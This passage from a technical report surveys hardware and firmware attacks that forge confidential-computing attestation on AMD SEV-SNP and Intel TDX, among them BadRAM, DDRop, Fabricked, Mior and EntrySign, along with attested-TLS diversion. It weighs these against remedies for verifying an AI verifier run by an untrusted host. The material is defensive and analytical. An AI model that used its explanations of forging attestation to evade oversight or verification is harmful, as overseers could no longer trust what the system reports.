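### Where the processor keeps the measurement

On AMD machines, the secure processor keeps a 4-kilobyte record, called the guest context page, for each confidential virtual machine. Schlüter and colleagues explain that it holds the launch measurement and the policy, including the debug setting. The secure processor encrypts the page with a key that it generates each time the machine starts. But nothing checks the page's integrity, so the secure processor can't detect whether someone has swapped one piece of encrypted data for another.

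Only the ownership table, which AMD calls the Reverse Map Table (RMP), keeps the host from changing guest context pages. It protects the secure processor's pages as well as those of virtual machines. The RMP is in ordinary memory too, and some of its entries protect the pages that hold it. A host that can change those entries can change the whole table, and then any guest context page.

Suppose the agreed verifier's measurement is 4A, which the secure processor stores in encrypted form as D7. The altered verifier's measurement is B2, stored as 61. The host doesn't know the encryption key, but it can start the agreed verifier once, copy D7, and later write D7 over the altered verifier's 61. When the altered verifier requests a report, the secure processor decrypts D7, gets 4A, and signs a report containing 4A.

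The same access lets the host turn on debugging in a virtual machine that started without it. The host can't tell which encrypted value means "on", but any change to the encrypted data makes it decrypt to random bits, which gives the debug bit an even chance of being on. Schlüter and colleagues needed an average of 1.97 tries over 1,006 runs, and an attack took 1.59 milliseconds on average. The virtual machine can't detect the failed tries. Once debugging is on, the host can read and change the virtual machine's memory.

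For the AI verifier, this is as bad as a forged measurement. The report correctly shows that the agreed verifier started, but the host can change the verifier's finding in memory before the verifier hashes it into the report. The checker can't rely on a second report to reveal the debug setting, because the host could restore the original encrypted data before the verifier requests that report.

### BadRAM and the alias check

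Each memory module has a small chip that stores data about the module, including its size, and the machine reads this data when it starts. In the BadRAM attack, made public in December 2024, researchers changed the data so that a module appeared to be twice its real size. According to SecurityWeek, the processor then used an address bit that the module didn't have, so two addresses led to the same memory location. The RMP protected a page at its normal address, but the host could write to the page through the other one.

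De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025), in *BadRAM*, broke SEV-SNP's attestation end to end with an attack that they say costs about $10 in total and requires access to the memory module only once. Some hosts could carry it out without opening the server. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, an attacker can do this with administrator rights if the module doesn't lock its size data, or with control over how the machine verifies BIOS updates.

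AMD fixed the flaw with the alias check, the start-up test whose result appears in bit 5 of the report's PLATFORM_INFO field. The bit resets at every restart and stays off until the machine passes the test. AMD lists Milan, Genoa and their variants as affected, but not Turin. It asks for SNP firmware version 23 or higher on Milan and 22 or higher on Genoa. It released that firmware on October 1, 2024, ten weeks before it published the flaw. AMD also recommends memory modules that lock their size data, but a checker can't tell from a report whether the host has them.

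Intel's servers already had an alias check. According to De Meulemeester and Wilke, the servers also store extra information with the data in memory, such as a bit that marks pages belonging to SGX or TDX. SecurityWeek reports that SGX's protections stopped the researchers from replaying or corrupting encrypted data.

### Battering RAM

The alias check runs only when the machine starts. In 2025 researchers built an interposer, Battering RAM, that behaves like a plain connection during the check and creates the alias afterwards. It costs under $50 to build, according to Keysight (2025). Unlike the passive interposers used to steal Intel's signing keys, it redirects data, so a host can record encrypted data in one place and replay it in another. On AMD, the researchers replayed a recorded launch measurement to obtain false attestation for SEV-SNP virtual machines. On Intel, they could read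 and change the memory of SGX enclaves.

The alias bit doesn't help against this attack, because no alias exists when the machine checks for one at start-up. Shen and Qin also describe the interposer as evading this check. AMD plans no fix.

Battering RAM works only with DDR4 memory. Milan uses DDR4, while Genoa and Turin use DDR5, so the attack doesn't affect a checker that already refuses Milan because of its leaked keys. DDR5 sends commands in a different format, which makes the address trick impractical. For about a year, therefore, there was no demonstrated interposer that altered data on current servers.

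### DDRop

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) described a DDR5 interposer that drops chosen writes to memory. Its parts cost $159, and installing it takes minutes. The researchers have released the board designs and firmware, so a host wouldn't need to develop its own.

Once the interposer is in place, the host does everything else in software. The interposer causes the memory module to reject a write as faulty and keeps the error signal from reaching the processor. The old data stays in memory, and the processor later reads it as if it were new. The encryption can't detect this, because the old data was correctly encrypted when the processor wrote it. Server TEEs don't guarantee that the data in memory is the latest version, a property called freshness.

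On Intel TDX, the researchers used these missing writes to forge reports. Every virtual machine has page tables, which translate the addresses its software uses into physical memory locations. The TDX module manages these tables and encrypts them with the virtual machine's own key, so that a host can't direct a virtual machine to memory it shouldn't reach. When the module adds a new page to the tables, it fills the page with empty entries. The researchers dropped those writes, so the page kept older data they had prepared, which decrypted into entries of their choice. This let their own virtual machine reach any location in the server's memory, and it worked every time.

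One of those locations was the TDX module's record of that virtual machine, including its launch measurement. The module encrypts this record with the virtual machine's key too, so the virtual machine could write a new measurement into it. The virtual machine then requested a report, and the module returned a valid one with the forged measurement.

TDX has an optional mode, which Intel calls cryptographic integrity, that prevents a virtual machine from tampering with data that belongs to a different key. The forgery still works in this mode because the attacker's virtual machine changes data under its own key. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers read another virtual machine's memory and turned on its debugging only in the default mode. The optional mode may therefore prevent a host from breaking into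 the agreed AI verifier, but it doesn't prevent the host from running an altered verifier and passing it off as the agreed one.

DDRop also works on AMD machines, where it can make a protected virtual machine use outdated data. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe forging reports only on Intel machines.

The attack needs physical access, which the researchers say an attacker could get through, for example, bribed technicians, tampering during delivery, or a government order. The host of an AI verifier already has physical access.

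A general fix is unlikely soon. De Meulemeester and Wilke name two thorough remedies for attacks on memory: stronger cryptography, and memory built much more closely into the processor. Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned the first in their current server designs. The second limits how much memory a machine can have, and large AI models need a lot of it.

### RMPocalypse

On AMD machines, a host has also been able to forge reports without touching the hardware, by attacking while the secure processor sets up the RMP. The RMP protects itself once it is set up. Until then, it depends on temporary protections that the secure processor puts in place.

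*RMPocalypse* (2025), by researchers at ETH Zurich, showed that those protections were incomplete, so the main processor's cores could still write to the table at that point. A single 8-byte write was enough, because one corrupted entry let the attacker corrupt the rest. The attack works every time, and the researchers confirmed it on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the cores in Milan, Genoa and Turin. They used it to forge attestation, turn on debugging, insert code into a virtual machine, and restore its processor registers to an earlier state.

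AMD has released fixes. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives the flaw a severity score of 6.0 out of 10. BadRAM scored 5.3, which AMD labels medium. These scores are a poor guide for a checker because the scoring system subtracts points when an attacker needs high privileges on the machine, and a dishonest host already has them. The checker should therefore apply the minimums from medium-severity bulletins as strictly as those from high-severity ones.

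### Fabricked

Fabricked attacks the network that connects the smaller chips inside an AMD server processor. This network, the Infinity Fabric, carries each memory request to its destination. It uses one set of routing rules for ordinary memory and another for devices such as graphics cards, which software also reaches through memory addresses. The secure processor writes the rules for ordinary memory and locks them. The BIOS writes the rules for devices, then sends the secure processor a request to lock those too.

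AMD doesn't include this part of the BIOS in the TCB, since motherboard makers and cloud companies supply it. A dishonest host can therefore install a BIOS that never requests the lock. The first of two flaws was that the secure processor didn't check for this. That flaw alone would have been harmless, because the secure processor doesn't use device memory for anything that matters to security.

Schlüter and colleagues found the other flaw by experiment. They wrote device rules that overlapped with ordinary memory, then checked which requests were misrouted. Requests from the main cores for ordinary memory ignored the device rules. But when the secure processor tried to fill in the RMP, the table in memory remained all zeros. The Infinity Fabric had applied the device rules to the secure processor's writes first and sent them to a place where no device responded. According to Tom's Hardware,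 the platform still reported that SEV-SNP had started successfully. The host could therefore prepare its own version of the RMP and have the secure processor's version discarded.

The researchers tested this on an EPYC 9135, a Turin processor. They started an altered virtual machine and requested a report, which correctly showed a different measurement from that of the unaltered machine. They then replaced the stored measurement, and the next report matched the unaltered machine's. This worked in every attempt.

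The researchers had no suitable motherboard for Milan or Genoa. They didn't rent a cloud machine for the test because cloud companies restrict BIOS changes and a failed change could have ruined the server. AMD later listed minimum firmware versions for both generations as well.

Many motherboards accept only a BIOS that the manufacturer has signed. This would stop some attackers, but SEV-SNP doesn't interact with that protection, so a checker can't confirm from a report that it is in place. Large cloud companies often design their own boards, and those that do can sign any BIOS they like.

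Schlüter and colleagues proposed two repairs. The secure processor could check the lock, or set it itself, and then recompute which addresses belong to memory and which to devices. Alternatively, AMD could make the hardware route the secure processor's requests by the rules for ordinary memory, as it does for the main cores. They couldn't tell whether this second repair would need new processors.

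Cloud companies have to learn about a firmware flaw before their customers do, so that they can install the patch, but with enclaves the cloud company may be the attacker. An AI verifier's host is in the same position. If it receives new firmware months before AMD publishes the flaw, its engineers can compare the new version with the old one and may discover what AMD repaired.

### BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior

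The same ETH Zurich group found three more ways to misdirect the secure processor. BreakFAST gave the host control of the chip's internal settings by redirecting the secure processor's memory writes to them. XCA attributes this partly to the secure processor using its full privileges even for memory accesses that didn't need them. The researchers switched off the protection that keeps devices out of confidential memory, which let any device with direct memory access reach it.

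Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *Staleus*, found a setting that makes the secure processor look for data only in main memory, without changing the destination of its requests. Normally it receives the newest copy, even if that copy is in a main core's cache. With the setting changed, it reads outdated data, or writes data that an older cached copy later overwrites. The researchers used this to change a guest context page and turn on debugging. The launch measurement is on the same page, so a forged report should also be possible.

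Mior became public in November 2026 and, like Fabricked, interferes with how the RMP is set up. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team believes that the secure processor reads back what it has written to the table to check it, and this check would fail if the writes vanished. The researchers therefore sent the writes to the memory of a graphics card, which stored the values and returned them on request. XCA explains that the secure processor's checks passed while the real protections remained uninitialised.

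In one test, the team turned on debugging in all 1,000 attempts. In another, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's reports described the harmless software. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding on.

| Attack | What the host must control | Processors tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 | 100% |
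| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | EPYC 9135 (Turin) | 100% for forged reports |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | EPYC 9334 (Genoa), EPYC 9135 (Turin) | 100% |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124 (Genoa), EPYC 9135 (Turin) | 100% |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | EPYC 9135 (Turin) | 100% for debugging; the team also forged reports |

Mior is a separate flaw from Fabricked, and the Fabricked fix doesn't stop it. AMD lists new SEV firmware dated August 12, 2026, and planned to give server makers new platform firmware in December, which they then have to turn into BIOS updates. If a complete fix needs both parts, as AMD's list suggests, someone checking a report in early December 2026 can't expect any Turin machine to have it. The Mior paper suggests that Milan and Genoa may be affected too, but doesn't test them for lack of a setup that allowed BIOS changes.

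AMD treats these software attacks as its responsibility and issues fixes or advisories for them, which makes them easier to defend against than the physical attacks. But it has fixed the flaws one at a time. Most had different causes, so AMD learned little about the next flaw from fixing the last. A checker that requires the newest firmware is protected against the attacks researchers have reported, but more are likely.

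### Why the software attacks are all on AMD

Nobody has published a version of these five attacks for Intel TDX, and Intel's design may be safer in one respect. It has no separate secure processor whose memory traffic a host could redirect, and Schlüter and Shinde say that Staleus therefore doesn't apply to it. Intel instead uses signed modules and microcode on the main cores to verify that the BIOS has set up the machine correctly.

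Fabricked first considered studying Intel too, but soon gave up because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. It turned to AMD, whose published documentation and source code made the work possible. A Google security review examined what a malicious BIOS could do to TDX and found no weakness, though it criticized the lack of specifications and source code. The review is better evidence for Intel's security than the absence of published attacks. XCA leaves open whether Intel's processors have flaws similar to the one behind BreakFAST.

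To give the AI verifier a false report, a host with an Intel machine would probably need a DDRop interposer or a passive one that steals the key. On an AMD machine with a flaw that AMD hasn't fixed, changing software may be enough.

### EntrySign and unauthorised microcode

AMD signs each microcode update, and the processor checks the signature before loading it. The check relied on a hash function so weak that Google researchers could get the processor to accept their own microcode as AMD's. They named the attack EntrySign.

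AMD says that an attacker with administrator rights could load malicious microcode to break the confidentiality and integrity of a confidential virtual machine. It rates the flaw's severity 7.2 (high). AMD doesn't describe a forged report, but the host could forge one if the microcode let it bypass the RMP, because it could then change the stored measurement as in the attacks above.

The flaw is in the part of the processor that loads microcode, and AMD can't replace that part in chips it has sold. AMD released new microcode that blocks the loading of malicious updates, along with SEV firmware that lets a report show that the fix is installed.

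| Processor | What the report must show | Fix released |
|---|---|---|
| Milan | SNP firmware 24 | December 13, 2024 |
| Genoa and Siena | SNP firmware 23 | December 16, 2024 |
| Turin | SEV firmware build 1.55.59 | Planned for April 2025 |

For Turin, AMD gives a firmware build but no security version number, so a checker has to look at the report's build number. For Milan and Genoa, a checker that already applies the higher minimums for Fabricked doesn't need to do anything extra, because those minimums also cover BadRAM and EntrySign.

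AMD published the bulletin on February 3, 2025, but didn't add Zen 5 to the affected processors until April 7. For those 63 days, a checker that followed the bulletin would have treated Zen 5 Turin processors as safe, and might have advised a host to switch to them. A processor missing from AMD's list of affected products may simply not have been fully tested yet.

### How these attacks compare with a stolen key

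| Attack | Access needed | Forged report | Patch | Does the fix show in the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | One-time access to a memory module, or administrator rights if the module is unlocked | Demonstrated on AMD | Yes | Yes, through the SNP firmware version and the alias bit |
| Battering RAM | Physical access to fit an interposer, and control of the host's software | Demonstrated on AMD with DDR4 | None planned by AMD | No fix to show |
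| DDRop | Brief physical access, and control of the host's software | Demonstrated on Intel TDX | None known | No fix to show |
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Demonstrated on AMD | Yes | Probably, through the SNP firmware version |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Demonstrated on AMD | Yes | Yes, through the SNP firmware version and, on Milan, a mitigation bit |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Demonstrated on AMD | Yes | AMD has removed the values from its bulletin |
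| Staleus | Hypervisor | Follows from the changed guest context page | AMD issued an advisory | Unclear |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device | Demonstrated on AMD | SEV firmware released, platform firmware planned for December 2026 | Probably, through the SNP firmware version |
| EntrySign | Administrator rights | Follows from control of the microcode | Yes | Yes, through the SNP firmware version or build |

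A stolen key works on any computer, whereas the attacks in the table require the host to start the altered verifier on the compromised machine each time, and the resulting report contains that machine's chip identifier. A list of accepted chips would therefore exclude compromised machines that aren't on it, but the host of an AI verifier has the most reason to attack the machine that is.

Updates also work better against these attacks when the flaw is in firmware. In RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior, the host changes data that the secure processor relies on but leaves its firmware alone. The secure processor still signs with the key for the version it is running, so a verifier can reject reports from vulnerable firmware by raising the minimum version it accepts. This doesn't work against a host that has Milan's root seed.

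A host with a stolen key can forge reports while its machine looks normal. If the host instead uses an interposer or an altered BIOS, it has to be in place when the machine produces the false report. An inspector who arrived then might find it, though the host could remove it within minutes.

These attacks are still a more likely threat than key theft on AMD's current processors. Shen and Qin point out that attacks on memory generally require less of an attacker than fault injection, such as voltage glitching. Researchers have already forged reports on both Genoa and Turin, and no key theft is known on either.

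Findings that a checker accepted before the fixes are still in doubt. In September 2025, a fully updated Turin machine was still vulnerable to RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior. If an AI verifier ran on such a machine then, a host that knew of any one of these attacks could have replaced the verifier without leaving a sign in the report.

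## How to tie a report to a known machine

An attestation report identifies software and firmware but not the machine's location, as Rezabek and colleagues point out. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the Ritual engineer notes that Google publishes the virtual firmware its confidential virtual machines start with, so he could start the same file on a server in his basement. The resulting Intel quote would look exactly like one from Google's data centre, because Google signs nothing to show that the processor is its own.

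A valid report also doesn't show that the checker is communicating with the machine that produced it. Researchers have demonstrated this with graphics processors and with encrypted connections.

### A borrowed report from a graphics processor

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues forged Intel quotes and tried them on dstack, a toolkit for running ordinary applications in TDX virtual machines. Two of the applications, a programming tool and a chat interface for a language model, also relied on a report from an Nvidia graphics processor. The researchers presented a genuine report from another computer's graphics processor as their own. Nvidia's checks passed, although the workloads were running without any TEE.

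This worked because nothing in the Nvidia report tied it to the CPU in the same machine. Normally, only the software in the confidential virtual machine makes that link, and a forged CPU report breaks it. The host of an AI verifier could then borrow or rent a suitable GPU just long enough to get a report, and afterwards run an altered model on any hardware.

### Diverted connections

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, begins with a handshake in which the server sends a certificate identifying it and both sides agree on secret keys. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the client can tell that the connection ends inside a TEE running the expected software.

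Some versions send the report in place of the ordinary certificate. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that an attacker can divert such a connection to a different server. The client knows what software it has reached but not whose server it is. According to slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, the measurement doesn't cover the server's name, so the new server can even be in another data centre.

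*TEE Anchor* argues that this diversion matters only if the new machine is open to physical attack, because any TEE running approved software is as good as any other. That may be true for a customer who wants a calculation done, but a second machine running the agreed AI verifier may be reading doctored records.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks in which the client receives a genuine report but is connected to the attacker. It examines whether a report sent during the handshake can be tied to the connection, which is usually done by putting a value from the connection in the report's 64 free bytes. The researchers modelled seven choices of value in ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for attacks, and found all seven insecure.

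A TLS connection derives its keys in stages, and the researchers define three corresponding levels of binding. Level 1 ties the report to the secret that the client and server first agree on, level 2 to the key that the client uses during the handshake, and level 3 to the key that encrypts the client's application data.

| Method | Value in the report | Where developers used it | Highest level reached |
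|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's random value from TLS | Meta's Private Processing, earlier specification | None |
| 2 | A separate random value for attestation | No product named | None |
| 3 | The early exporter, which both sides compute from the client's first message | No product named | 1 |
| 4 | The server's public key | No product named | None |
| 5 | Methods 2 and 3 combined | No product named | 1 |
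| 6 | Methods 2 and 4 combined | Contrast from Edgeless Systems, Cocos AI, a test project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, Meta's updated specification | None |
| 7 | Methods 2, 3 and 4 combined | A draft internet standard | 1 |

Sardar and colleagues propose a design that reaches level 2, but they doubt that any report sent during the handshake can reach level 3 without further assumptions. This is probably because the key for the client's data depends on the whole handshake up to the server's last message, and the server sends the report before that message.

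With method 1, the attacker needs no secret. They forward the client's random value to a genuine machine and return its report. With methods 4 and 6, the report contains the server's public key, so the attacker also needs the matching private key, which is supposed to stay inside the confidential virtual machine.

Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina develop Cocos AI, a platform for joint computing on confidential data. Their reply, *TLS and TEEs*, admits the weakness but says that an attacker must first break the TEE's memory protection and also intercept the connection. They consider that difficult on well-configured current hardware, but accept that a design shouldn't depend on one assumption. The assumption is weak for a host with an interposer, since Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis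 of Attested TLS*, adds that a key can escape through a software bug or because someone outside the TEE supplied it.

### How the developers responded

The researchers reported the flaw to the first developer, Cocos AI, in October 2025. It entered the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697 on March 26, 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw in December 2025, published an advisory in March 2026 and two more, rated 9.1, in August |
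| Confidential Computing Consortium's test project | Declared vulnerable on July 17, 2026, and archived five days later |
| Privasys | Acknowledged the flaw in July and moved attestation to after the handshake on September 4 |
| Contrast | Published advisories on July 29 and August 24; still vulnerable on September 10, according to the researchers |
| Meta's Private Processing | Updated its specification; still vulnerable on September 10, according to the researchers |

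A later version of the draft standard in the last row of the earlier table was withdrawn on July 23. Cocos AI has also changed its design. *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, describes a version that reaches level 2 and that they say fixes the flaw in the March advisory. The security company Trail of Bits missed the attack when it reviewed Meta's system. According to Sardar, the review didn't use the kind of formal analysis that found the attack.

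Sardar and colleagues compare the score of 7.5 with 5.9 for Fabricked and 5.3 for BadRAM, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of the technology. The scores are poor evidence for this, because they are lower for attacks that require privileges the host already has. For a checker who suspects the host, Fabricked is at least as serious as the flaw that scored 7.5.

The researchers recommend sending the report after the handshake, when the final keys exist. As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attacks on this approach. Miladinovic and colleagues object that the first data would then travel before the client had checked anything. A client can avoid this by waiting until the report has passed its checks. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a client-side gate that lets the server's half of the handshake through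 but holds back the client's last handshake message and all its data until then.

The AI verifier may not need attested TLS, because the hash in its report protects the finding over any connection. But if the checker sends something secret, such as test questions or the key to encrypted model weights, a diverted or relayed connection could deliver it to the host. Even when the connection is perfectly bound, the checker still has to find out whether the machine at the other end is the one that inspectors saw.

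### Lists of accepted processors

The simplest remedy is a list of processor identifiers. An AMD report signed with a VCEK contains one, unless the host has blanked it. On Intel, the identifier is in the PCK certificate and is called the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID). The checker verifies the report as usual, then looks for the identifier on its list. Listing identifiers works better than listing keys, because keys change with every firmware recovery.

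TEE Anchor turns the list into certificates. The organisation that runs the machines signs one for each processor's identifier, and the checker compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the report. A report forged with a key stolen from an unlisted processor fails, because the vendor's certificate ties that key to an identifier the organisation hasn't certified. The method works for Intel and AMD, and added about 5 milliseconds in tests. The code is public.

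The Ritual engineer found that every affected blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had some control over who could join or added one. Secret Network, for example, now automatically admits machines hosted on Microsoft's cloud but requires approval for others.

A list of known processors is only as reliable as the method used to collect their identifiers. Participants in the internet standards debate on attested TLS have asked how a checker can obtain legitimate ones. If the host supplies them, it can list any processor it likes, including one whose key it has already stolen. Inspectors could collect them on site, but they would first have to disconnect the machine from every network, because it might otherwise pass their request to another machine and return that machine's report. Even then, the host could swap the processor after they left.

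### Endorsement by the owner or the cloud company

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a standard format for an owner's signature. The owner collects each machine's Platform Instance ID and signs a statement that it controls that machine. The checker compares this ID with the one in the PCK certificate. If the owner resets the machine's SGX keys to their factory state, the ID changes, so old endorsements no longer match.

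In the first half of 2026 the Ritual engineer wrote that Intel hadn't yet released the tools, but TEE Anchor reported in September that Intel now ships POE with its attestation software. Owners still have to issue endorsements and get them to checkers separately from the quote, though a planned version would include them in it. POE covers only SGX and TDX.

AMD's nearest equivalent is the VLEK, whose certificate names the cloud company but not the chip. AMD seems to offer it only to cloud companies.

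The large cloud companies differ in what they sign:

- Microsoft's Azure gives each confidential virtual machine a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a software version of the security chip that records how a computer started. Microsoft certifies its key, which shows that the machine is in Azure. But the processor's launch measurement covers Microsoft's own supervising software instead of the customer's system, and nobody outside can confirm that this software matches the published source code.
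- Amazon's Nitro puts everything in one document with Amazon's signature. It is easy to check, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's TEEs do and offers no protection against an insider at Amazon with physical access.
- Google signs tokens for Confidential Space, a service that runs customers' containers (packaged programs). In early 2026 it had no such signature for ordinary confidential virtual machines. Work on one was reportedly under way, with a possible release by the middle of the year.

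With any of these, the checker trusts the cloud company, its staff and its government. The Ritual engineer mentions national security letters, which let the US government demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. Two US companies with a contract might accept that risk, but a state that has signed a treaty with the United States probably couldn't.

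### Data Center Execution Assurance

An owner's signature on an identifier shows who claims the processor, but it gives no information about the host software running beside the virtual machine. Rezabek and colleagues propose a check that covers both, called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It combines the processor's report with a signed statement from a TPM whose certificate the cloud company issued.

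A TDX report and a virtual TPM's report can be linked through the start-up process. While a TDX virtual machine starts, the processor records hashes of its firmware settings, kernel and applications in the runtime registers. The virtual TPM records the same events in its own registers. Software inside the virtual machine obtains both sets of records, and a checker can see whether they agree. The virtual firmware's hash alone wouldn't be enough, since many machines use the same firmware.

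When the customer rents a whole physical server, DCEA also uses Intel's Trusted Execution Technology to record measurements of the server's firmware, boot loader and hypervisor in the physical TPM. The TPM releases its signing key only if those measurements match the expected ones. This is meant to stop a malicious hypervisor from pairing a report from one machine with a TPM statement from another. Rezabek and colleagues proved this property in a formal model and built a prototype on rented Google servers with TDX. The method doesn't yet work on AMD processors, because SEV-SNP has no runtime registers.

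TEE Anchor objects that TPMs have also had flaws, including one that could be exploited without physical access, and that getting a statement from one takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. The delay hardly matters for an AI verifier that reports every few months. The method's assumption about the data centre matters more. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, arguing that it would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own machines.

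### Witnesses and the Proof of Cloud Alliance

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project from Rezabek and colleagues' paper of the same name, relies on in-person checks instead. Members visit a machine, confirm that a particular processor is in a particular provider's facility, and record the match in a shared register. Adding an entry takes a majority vote. This helps when the operator can't or won't sign an endorsement.

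The Alliance's plan has three levels. Level 1 uses human witnesses, level 2 would add DCEA, and level 3 would add continuous monitoring. When the Ritual engineer described the plan in the first half of 2026, only level 1 was in operation and the public register had no search interface. Visiting every processor is slow, but it would be manageable for an agreement that covers a handful of AI verifiers, and the parties could appoint their own witnesses.

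### When the host owns the building

All of these remedies were designed for machines whose operators do not want to attack them. TEE Anchor explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, so it protects only against keys stolen from machines that are not on the list.

Suppose inspectors list one Xeon server that the host will use for the AI verifier. The host attaches an interposer, copies the processor's PCK and removes the interposer. It can then use a laptop to forge quotes that contain the agreed measurement and the checker's latest random value. The PCK certificate contains the listed identifier because the key comes from the listed processor. An owner's endorsement and the witnesses' entry match too. DCEA would also ask for a TPM statement, but the host could presumably start the server with the approved software, obtain a genuine statement, and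 present it with the forged quote.

| Remedy | What the checker must still trust | Available in late 2026? | Against a host who owns the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of processor identifiers | Whoever collected the identifiers, and whoever guards the machines | Yes | Excludes other machines, but not a key stolen from a listed one |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The owner | Yes, for Intel, where owners issue endorsements | No help; the host is the owner |
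| Cloud company's signature | The company, its staff and its government | Yes on Azure and Amazon; on Google for containers | No help if the host is the company |
| DCEA | The data centre and the TPM | Prototype only | No help; the host is the data centre |
| Proof of Cloud | The witnesses, and the guards after they leave | Level 1 at least | Covers the day of the visit |

On AMD, a host can get past the list of known machines without stealing a key, because a machine vulnerable to Mior can sign false reports that contain its own, correctly listed identifier.

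A list is still useful because it forces the host to attack one of a few machines that the inspectors know, so they can concentrate their precautions there. They might seal the memory slots and keep a camera on the server, or post their own guard. For an Intel processor, these precautions must cover the whole life of its current PCK, so a yearly visit isn't enough. For an AMD processor, the checker also needs the latest minimum firmware versions, because a seal doesn't stop a software attack.

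Another possibility is to move the verifier to a building that neither party controls, where a third party's signature would be meaningful evidence. The Ritual engineer's analysis of networks with many operators shows the tradeoff. If the model gives the same output for the same input, running a job at several sites makes a false result easier to catch, since one honest operator is enough to notice that the outputs differ. But every site that holds the host's records is another place where they can leak, so the host takes on more risk with each site added for the checker's benefit.

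## How to revoke a compromised key and readmit a machine

If an inspector finds a broken seal on a listed server, or a researcher publishes a new attack on its processor, the checker has to treat the machine's signing key as possibly stolen. It then has to work out how many machines the problem affects, refuse their keys, patch or retire the machines, enrol the patched ones again, and re-examine the reports it has already accepted. The checker of an AI verifier needs a report only every few months, so it can refuse everything from the machine on the first day and investigate afterwards.

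### How a checker would find out

News of a compromise usually comes from researchers or vendors and concerns a type of processor. The checker can rarely tell from this news whether anyone has stolen the key of the particular machine it relies on.

The reports themselves are little help, because someone with a signing key can fill in every field correctly. A checker that keeps and compares all the reports it receives can catch only careless forgers. For example, reports for the same chip might show older firmware in June than in March, or a build number that doesn't belong to its security version. A new report that arrives while inspectors have the machine switched off would prove that someone has the key elsewhere, but a cheating host would avoid sending one then.

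The lack of known TEE.fail attacks outside research is therefore weak evidence that there have been none. A checker that accepts a good forgery reports no error, so the public record would look much the same even after a hundred successful forgeries.

### How many machines a compromise affects

The answer depends on which secret the attacker has.

| What the attacker has | Which reports they can forge | What the checker can do |
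|---|---|---|
| One PCK | Those of one Intel server at one firmware level | Refuse that key, once the server has a new one |
| The seed for one AMD bootloader version | Those of one chip at that bootloader version and older ones | Raise the minimum version |
| An AMD root seed | Those of one chip at every version | Refuse the chip for good |
| A cloud company's VLEK | Reports that could have come from any of the company's machines of that generation | Refuse VLEK signatures |
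| A way to run code on every chip of a generation | Those of any chip the attacker can reach, at the versions that the flaw exposes | Raise the minimum version, if the newer keys are safe |
| A vendor's intermediate or root key | Those of every processor whose certificate depends on it | Refuse them all until the vendor replaces the key |

If inspectors find an interposer on one of the host's Intel servers, the host could also have attached one to any other Intel server in the building.

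A break in the signature algorithm itself would have the widest effect. AMD signs its certificates with RSA and its reports with ECDSA, while Intel uses ECDSA for both.

### What Intel can revoke

Intel can revoke the key of a single server. According to Intel (2020), three of its certificate authorities each publish a signed list of revoked certificates. One list covers servers that can take several processors, and another covers machines with a single processor. The root authority's list covers the certificates it has issued, such as the two intermediate ones. An owner or checker that suspects a theft can report it to Intel, but only Intel can add an entry.

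Unless Intel revokes its certificate, a stolen PCK can stay usable for years, because the certificate is valid for about seven. Each revocation covers only one certificate, and a server has a different PCK for each firmware level. A thief who controlled the server could have started it with older microcode and taken the keys for older levels too, so Intel would have to revoke all of the server's certificates.

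After TEE.fail, Intel revoked the key behind the researchers' online demonstration. The sample checking program that came with the demonstration kept accepting the forgeries because it used a saved copy of the old revocation list. Intel asked people who check reports to refresh their copies.

There is no public sign that Intel revoked any other key because of TEE.fail. It could hardly have revoked every vulnerable server, since that would have ended attestation on its current server processors. Intel does seem prepared for longer revocation lists, as it mentions a larger verification enclave "to support long Certificate Revocation List" in the release notes for version 1.24.100.2 of its checking software.

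### What AMD can revoke

AMD can't revoke a single chip's key in the same way. Its revocation list for each product line identifies certificates by serial number, and every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero. An entry for zero would therefore match every VCEK certificate of that generation. In practice, the list is useful only for revoking an intermediate key.

AMD apparently never meant to use its revocation list for anything but the ASK. Google's *verify.go*, part of the go-sev-guest library, compares the list only with the ASK. In a comment, the developers say that after discussions with AMD, they don't expect the company ever to revoke a VCEK, because newer version numbers replace old certificates. That reasoning holds for a key stolen from old firmware, but not for a stolen root seed, which gives the thief the keys for newer versions as well.

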